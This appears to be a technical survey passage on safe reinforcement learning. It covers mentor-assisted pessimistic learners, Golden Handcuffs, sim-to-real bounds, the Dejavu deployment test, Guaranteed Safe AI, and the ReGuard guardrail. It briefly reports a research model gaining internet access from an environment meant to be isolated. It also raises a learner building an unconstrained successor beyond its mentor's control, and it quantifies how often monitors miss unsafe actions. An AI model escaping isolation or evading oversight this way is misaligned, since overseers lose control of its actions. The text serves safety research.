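A finite list of hypotheses is unrealistic for a complicated world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list, such as every program that could generate the observations, as long as the list includes the truth. The learner ranks these world-models by their current probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case return among the models it has kept.

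To decide whether to ask the mentor, the learner draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It asks if the mentor's return in that world would exceed the learner's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero. Real rewards are always above some small positive level, so an estimate of zero means that for every plan, at least one model the learner has kept predicts disaster.

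Suppose a cleaning robot has never mixed bleach with acid, and nobody has told it that the mixture gives off poisonous gas. The true world-model has a twin that makes the same predictions until the robot first mixes them, and then predicts zero reward forever. Both models fit the data equally well until then, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is close enough to 1, the twin remains among the models the robot has kept, so the worst-case return from mixing the chemicals is zero. The robot then either does something else or asks the mentor.

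The probability that the robot ever causes E before the mentor does is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the twin's probability as a fraction of the true model's. With w = 1% and c = 1/1,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. An initial period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise w and so relax this requirement.

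Clauses of the form "until E happens" make the learner more cautious here, although they also allowed a learner to exploit an imitation of a trusted person. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but a program must be able to detect it within the computing limits set for the world-models.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The learner can even do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 0.5, the learner ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Its pessimism doesn't rule out heads, because the mentor has already chosen it.

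These performance results give no convergence rate, so the learner might need the mentor for a very long time. Like asymptotic optimality, they compare the two policies from the learner's current history, so they don't penalise the learner for having fallen into a trap earlier. Protection against traps has to come from the safety theorem. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

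### Asking constantly or failing almost surely

A learner can also decide when to ask for help by measuring how familiar a situation is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume what they call local generalisation. If the mentor took an action in one situation, taking it in another raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations, compared with what the mentor would do there. The learner never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

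Their first result is that if the number of questions the learner asks grows more slowly than the number of decisions it makes, its chance of catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

Suppose a program chooses between two drugs using a blood reading between 0 and 1, a range split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one drug is safe and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which satisfies local generalisation with L = 1. Which drug is safe varies randomly between sections, so asking the mentor about one section gives no information about the next.

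The program treats a million patients, spread evenly over the range, and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections go unexplored, so it has to guess for about 900,000 patients and gets half of them wrong. Each mistake carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding one altogether is about 1 in 77,000. More questions would help, but the worst case can have more sections in a longer run. The result holds even if the program knows L and every reading in advance.

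So the mentor's policy has to be simple, in addition to the local generalisation requirement. Simple here means that the policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. In the drug example, the class needs a VC dimension of 10,000, and this number grows with the length of the run. If the mentor gives one drug below some cut-off and the other above it, the VC dimension is 1. The theorem also requires either that the inputs don't concentrate too heavily on a few points or that the class is simple by a stricter measure, called the Littlestone dimension.

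Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that queries the mentor at random times and reduces the weight of any policy that disagrees with the answer, which limits the number of mistakes. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every recorded input where the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take, which limits how much each mistake can add to the chance of catastrophe. Over T decisions with n-dimensional inputs, the total added chance of catastrophe shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), so a longer planned run is safer overall if the algorithm's settings are chosen for that length.

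### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the learner and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it can't capture the loss from driving into a crater and staying there. In their 2025 work on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues compare separate runs by the learner and the mentor from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever and the learner reaches one that gives 0, the regret over T steps is almost T.

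The proof reuses the guarantee about catastrophes. The algorithm does not use rewards, so the guarantee holds simultaneously for every way of assigning penalties that satisfies local generalisation. The penalty can therefore measure how much more or less likely an action makes certain next states than the mentor's action would. If these differences add up to r over a run of T steps, the agent's run and the mentor's diverge with a probability of at most about r. Diverging can lose at most T points, so the regret is at most about rT. The average regret per step is then at most about r, which approaches zero as T grows.

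The regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a run of a million steps takes about 32,000 questions with one-dimensional states and about 530,000 with ten-dimensional ones. Plaut and colleagues describe this growth as barely slower than T when n is large. They expect recorded data could reduce the growth, because the learner wouldn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

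Unlike Kosoy's theorem, this one allows infinitely many states, but it requires the learner to measure the distance between states perfectly. That amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, which is still an unsolved problem for machine learning systems. The assumption of local generalisation can't be dropped, because without it avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for a simple class of mentor policies.

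### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to general environments with a simpler form of pessimism. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's initial beliefs allow rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the learner therefore believes that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot.

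If a plan has probability p of leading to a reward of −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance lowers this bound to −1. If the worst possible reward were 0, the same chance would lower the bound only from 1 to 0.998.

The learner normally follows the policy with the highest expected return under its beliefs. Two triggers give control to a mentor:

- **Safety.** If the best available value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
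- **Exploration.** At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of t.

The learner's beliefs cover every environment that a program could describe, with more weight on shorter programs. They therefore include one that behaves normally until E first happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. The simpler E is to describe, the more weight this environment has.

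This leads to the safety corollary. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a fixed constant, the learner's own policy never causes E before a mentor has done so. Cohen and Hutter's theorem allows a small probability of error, but this one doesn't. It also doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is. Once E has happened often enough, the learner may cause it too, and a larger L requires more precedents.

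Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least 10³⁰ even if C is zero. Raising L also makes the learner more dependent on its mentors. The expected number of times that the safety trigger applies is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is again the true environment's initial probability. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, this is about 7 million steps over the learner's whole life. With L = 10³⁰, it is about 7 × 10³³. These are upper bounds, so the real numbers may be much lower, but no theorem says so.

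The performance theorem allows several mentors and bounds regret against the best of them at order T^(2/3 + ε), for any small positive ε. More precisely, it limits the number of steps at which some mentor with a reasonable chance of being selected would do noticeably better by taking over. As with the pessimistic agent, the comparison starts from the learner's current history.

Exploration takes up about T^(2/3) log T of the first T steps, so its share shrinks toward zero over time. But with γ = 0.99 and the theorem's schedule, mentors would still choose about 70% of the actions around step one million, and their share wouldn't fall to 10% until about step 50 billion.

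Ebtekar and Cohen list several limits. No computer can run the learner exactly, and only experiments can show whether an approximation would balance safety and performance well enough for real tasks. The learner avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve anything that requires more skill than its mentors have. It might also build a successor without handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor even after taking control of the original.

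### What the mentor must know

The table compares the guarantees over T steps, leaving out constants and some logarithms. For delegative reinforcement learning, T is the effective horizon.

| Method | What the mentor must do | Number of questions | Can the learner surpass the mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Avoid every trap, and sometimes act optimally | T^(1/4) | Yes, it approaches the best possible return |
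| Pessimistic agent | Never cause the catastrophe | A vanishing share of steps, at no known rate | Yes, where there is a precedent |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Act safely, following a policy from a known simple class | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | No guarantee |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Act well, following a policy from a known simple class | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | No guarantee |
| Golden Handcuffs | Never cause the catastrophe | T^(2/3) log T | Yes, where there is a precedent |

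Kosoy's learner asks for help least and can improve most, but it starts with the most knowledge. It has a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and its mentor takes the best action some of the time. The learners in the two papers by Plaut and colleagues start with much less knowledge, but they learn only from the mentor's choices and ignore rewards, so nothing steers them towards a policy better than the mentor's.

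The pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs fall in between. They can combine familiar actions to earn more reward than the mentor does, as in the coin example, but they can't safely discover a simple kind of action that the mentor has never taken. If the only way to a higher reward is an exit that no mentor uses, they stay inside, as a learner in a fixed sandbox would.

All these methods also require more of a mentor than a safety filter requires of a fallback, which only has to work inside the sandbox. The mentor theorems have no sandbox. Kosoy's mentor has to be sane in every state, and Ebtekar and Cohen note that their mentors must avoid the bad event even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. For example, a driver who has never had an accident may still crash if the learner hands over the car in the middle of a skid.

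## Simulators, test environments and general AI systems

A learner in a simulator can fail and start again without doing real damage, so it needs neither a mentor nor a safety filter while it trains. The designers know the simulator completely because they wrote it, but they don't know how closely the real machine's behavior matches the simulation. A safety proof about the simulator applies to the real machine only if they can bound that difference.

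### From the simulator to the machine

Let T(· | s, a) be the real distribution of next states after action a in state s, and T̃(· | s, a) the simulator's. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Suppose this distance is at most ε for every state and action that a policy visits in the simulator, and that real and simulated runs start in the same way. Then over H steps,

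P(failure in the world) ≤ P(failure in the simulator) + Hε.

The proof pairs each real run with a simulated one and matches their random moves so that, at each step, the two runs diverge with probability at most ε. By the union bound, the probability that they diverge within H steps is at most Hε. If they don't diverge, the real run fails only if the simulated one does. If ε is 0.001, a policy that never fails in the simulator fails in at most 10% of real runs of 100 steps. For runs of 1,000 steps, the bound is 100%, so it is useless.

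Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a similar bound for expected cost. If no step costs more than c, the real expected cost exceeds the simulated one by at most

c/(1 − γ) × (ε₀ + γε_T/(1 − γ)),

where ε₀ is the distance between the two starting distributions and ε_T is the average distance between next-state distributions along the policy's simulated runs. With c = 1, γ = 0.99, identical starts and ε_T = 0.001, the difference can be as large as 9.9, on a scale from 0 to 100.

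A guarantee that failure never happens needs a limit on the next state itself. If the real next state is always within a distance g(s, a) of the simulator's prediction, the designers can set M(s, a) to all states within that distance, and the proof for a filtered learner applies unchanged. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes such a limit between a noise-free model and the average behaviour of a noisy system. The limit covers the whole state space and holds with a chosen confidence. If the noisy system is itself a simulator, the designers still need a second limit between that simulator and the machine.

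Measurements give a rough idea of the gap between a training simulator and more realistic conditions. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) trained a drone policy in one simulator and flew it 100 times in a more realistic one. Each flight's deepest intrusion into an obstacle's space averaged 18.8 millimetres, up from 0.1 in the training simulator, and the worst was 97.1. The paper suggests enlarging the obstacles by a similar margin during training. But even if later flights resemble these 100, each has about a 1% chance of a deeper intrusion than the worst so far. The physical drone flew ten of the test cases without any intrusions, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

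The gap between the simulator and the real system also depends on the policy. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives a five-state example in which the shortest path in the simulator passes through a state from which the real system can't recover. The policy with the highest simulated return takes that path, but a policy that takes another route never encounters the error. Designers who measure the gap along the fallback's usual routes therefore learn little about the gap for a policy that has learned to take different ones.

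### Training on many simulators

Domain randomisation trains a policy on a range of simulators, for example with braking strengths from 4 to 6. Proofs then typically assume that the real world is one of the simulators in the set, which *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) calls realizability. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that earlier work on safe transfer assumed that the dynamics relevant to safety stayed the same, and aims for a guarantee when they change.

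*SPiDR* (2025) increases the penalty on a simulated action when the randomised models predict different next states. The policy then learns to avoid situations where the designers' uncertainty matters most. As with SOOPER's ensemble of networks, the weakness is that the models may all make the same wrong prediction. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested environments.

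### Testing a policy before it acts

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, gives a safety guarantee that holds however bad the simulator is. It starts with a safe policy already running on the real system and trains a candidate replacement in simulation. Before the candidate acts on the real system, Dejavu estimates its cost there using data from the safe policy.

The estimate uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to runs that the candidate would produce more often than the old policy. Suppose the old policy accelerates early in 10% of runs, with an average cost of 3, and otherwise has an average cost of 1. The candidate would accelerate early in 20% of runs. Dejavu gives each run with early acceleration a weight of 2 and every other run a weight of 0.8/0.9. The candidate's expected cost is then 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the old policy. In a longer run, Dejavu multiplies the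 weights of successive decisions.

To decide when it has enough data, Dejavu places imaginary bets against the hypothesis that the candidate's cost is above the limit. It starts with a capital of 1, which tends to grow when the weighted costs are low. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Dejavu deploys the candidate once the capital reaches that level, and the designers can check after every batch of data without weakening the guarantee. In the paper's experiments, the first test had an α of about 0.019, so the capital had to grow about 53-fold.

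A system that keeps learning needs many such tests, and their error probabilities add up. Dejavu divides a fixed lifetime budget between them. In the simplest version, the first test gets half the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and these shares add up to 1 over an unlimited sequence. Dejavu also lets a successful test pass its share on to later ones. The main theorem is

P(any deployed policy ever has an expected cost above the limit) ≤ α₀ + α,

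where α₀ is the chance that the first policy was unsafe and α is the lifetime budget. The experiments used 0.025 and 0.075, for a total of 10%.

The simulator's accuracy affects only how much real data the test needs to establish that a candidate is safe. Suppose the real cost limit is 25 and training keeps the simulated cost below 10. If the simulator's error adds at most 9.9, the candidate is at least 5.1 below the limit, ignoring a small correction for cutting runs short. If the error doubles, the candidate may still be safe, but this is no longer assured, and the test may need far more data to establish it. When the data are noisy, halving the distance from the limit roughly quadruples the data needed.

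Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks with deliberately optimistic simulators, using 20 training runs for each. A running robot had a speed limit of 3.21 metres per second, a second robot had to reach a goal among 16 hazards, and a player had to cross a frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee on all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older method based on the same kind of test was safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. *SPiDR* was also safe, but it earned less and needed its penalty tuned to each task. Constrained policy optimisation, which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most but often deployed policies that broke the safety limit.

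The "real" environments were also simulations, so the experiments tested the statistics but not a physical machine. The theorem's guarantee covers only expected cost and requires independent runs, dynamics that never change, and a known maximum for the combined weights. Dejavu cuts off any weight above that maximum, which makes the candidate look safer than it is.

The old policy's data contain no information about actions it never takes. If that policy never uses the exit from the sandbox, reweighting its data cannot show whether a candidate that uses the exit is safe. Dejavu can therefore certify new combinations of familiar actions, but it needs outside knowledge to certify an action the old policy never took.

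### Isolated test environments

A simulator also runs on a real computer. A model of a simulated road covers the car and the wall, but not the computer's files or network connection. Training is harmless only if the learner can't affect anything outside the simulation. This is easy to ensure for a program that steers a toy car, but for an AI agent that writes and runs code, it assumes that the whole computer system is secure.

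OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's later approach, which combines training without live internet access with monitoring and other safeguards, so that safety depends less on isolation alone.

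Instead of a proof, OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

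### Guaranteed safe AI

A general AI system may act on computer networks, markets and people, and designers have no equations for these as accurate as those for a braking car. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) notes that even network security lacks a faithful model of the network, the attackers and the users.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose building such models anyway. A verifier would check the AI's outputs against the world model and a safety specification, so the AI itself could remain a black box, like the task policy behind a safety filter.

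The proposal ranks each component by the assurance it would give:

- **World model.** The scale starts with having no explicit model, followed by a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. Higher levels include models that human experts have fully audited and models proved to follow from the laws of physics.
- **Safety specification.** The lower levels rely on human judges' intuitions or on rules in ordinary language that another AI interprets. The higher ones use formal rules, and the highest would capture everything people want in every context.
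- **Verifier.** Ordinary testing is near the bottom. A strong guarantee needs at least a known limit on how much of the state space remains unchecked, and preferably a proven bound on the probability of failure.

The levels can differ within one system. A delivery robot might have an exact model of its own motors and a much less precise model of the people around it.

#### Where the fallback goes

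Dalrymple and colleagues place the fallback in the infrastructure around the AI. A monitor checks the world model's predictions against what actually happens. If they disagree, the system disables the main AI and a backup brings the system to a safe state. Switching off the AI isn't enough for a self-driving car, because the car is still moving.

This fallback has to work when the main model is wrong, whereas a safety filter's fallback protects against bad proposals from the task policy and relies on the same model as the filter. In the paper's self-driving example, the fallback therefore has its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions, and a shorter specification that covers only the core safety rules. For example, the main system might assume that other drivers stay in their lanes, while the fallback assumes only a maximum acceleration for each car. The fallback can help only if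 its weaker assumptions still hold and the monitor detects the problem early enough.

Designers can also limit how long each approval lasts. If the AI isn't verified again before its approval expires, it shuts down or switches to a safe mode. Each verification then has to cover only a short period.

#### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately by arguing that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 99% confidence over a million steps, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million. Someone still has to justify that number, and no test comparable to the three million braking steps is available for a model of human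 society.

Their second reply is that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a reasonable answer for deliberate plans, but an AI can cause an accident without predicting it. People may also be unable to check an accurate model inside a neural network.

They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and stating the assumptions helps outsiders find mistakes, but the assumptions may still be false.

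People are especially hard to model. The paper suggests specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety for all of them. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but a large set can make the system almost useless. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If every pedestrian's set includes stepping into the road at any moment, the car has to drive very slowly past each of them.

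Dalrymple, writing as davidad, published an earlier plan, now largely outdated, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. A commenter argued that searching for a policy that satisfies the theorem puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. The search may find a policy that satisfies it only because of an error in the model, much like the shortest path in the five-state example. To address this, the plan requires the policy to be safe in every model in a large set, in the hope that any such policy will prove unsafe in at least one of them. As with domain randomisation, this works only if the set includes a model close enough to reality.

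#### Can anyone specify harm?

The other main objection is that harm is hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure, such as a list of banned topics, may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system searches for loopholes.

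Dalrymple and colleagues suggest rules that are stricter than necessary but easier to state, and rules for whole systems instead of individual parts. Defining a collision, for example, is much easier than defining what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian in an image. They also expect AI to help by proposing rules and finding cases where two rules conflict.

In the discussion of the earlier plan, davidad argued that people shouldn't simply judge each plan informally, because informal judgements are inconsistent and laws have helped reduce serious harms by defining them more and more formally. The aim is a property that limits some of the worst outcomes, and it doesn't have to describe everything people value. Another commenter called the earlier plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with simpler worlds, and davidad agreed with that starting point.

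Narrow applications look more convincing. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably work only in permitted places. These applications have short specifications and need much smaller world models. They resemble the safety filters that engineers can already prove correct, so success with them would be only weak evidence that the approach could work for a general assistant.

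### A learned guardrail for language-model agents

Designers who can't write down a model of the world can instead train a monitor on examples of what goes wrong. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Pandya, Bland and colleagues do this for agents built on language models. Existing guardrails usually block a proposed output if they classify it as unsafe, but blocking is not always safe, since an agent that refuses to steer a moving car may cause a crash.

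Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that serves as both the monitor and the fallback. It learns a value for each situation, which is the smallest safety margin that the system will reach if it does its best to avoid failure:

V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of the margin).

Here z is the agent's internal representation of the text it has read. If V is negative, the system can no longer avoid failure. The monitor estimates the same quantity for each proposed action, and the fallback picks the action with the highest estimate. This is the reachability calculation described earlier, with a trained network in place of an exact solution.

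**Driving.** An agent had to steer a simulated car between obstacles using only a written description of its surroundings. The car failed in 18.8% of runs when ReGuard made every decision, in 13.2% when a version that knew the car's exact state did, and in 68.2% when the researchers prompted GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, to do the same job. When ReGuard filtered the decisions of three other agents, it raised their success rate more than a guardrail that could only stop the car did. It also did better than a monitor that looked one step ahead and had a separately trained fallback, because that monitor often reacted too late for the car to recover.

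In a shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items. One cart started with seven items costing $469.89. An unprotected agent left a $101.99 item in that cart and finished at $118.98, while ReGuard reached $40.94. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the other models with four or five. One failure in eight is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53%.

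ReGuard also advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model, and reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to urgent advice, the rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers told ReGuard which way to steer, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could identify the safe action.

These results are evidence that training on long-term consequences makes a guardrail more useful. They aren't a safety proof, which would require the guardrail to allow only actions from which the fallback can recover. In the driving task, ReGuard rejected only 56% of the actions from which its fallback went on to fail. If its errors were independent, an agent that proposed five such actions would get at least one past ReGuard about 94% of the time.

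A higher score would not close this gap by itself. The test measures how often the monitor is right in the situations the tested agents reached, but a different agent, or the same one after more training, may reach others. The simulated fallback in model predictive shielding avoids this problem because the filter checks each new action against a model the designers assume is correct. ReGuard has no such model when it runs. Pandya and colleagues also note that training ReGuard requires a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are unsafe, and that many of the tasks people give to AI agents don't yet have one.
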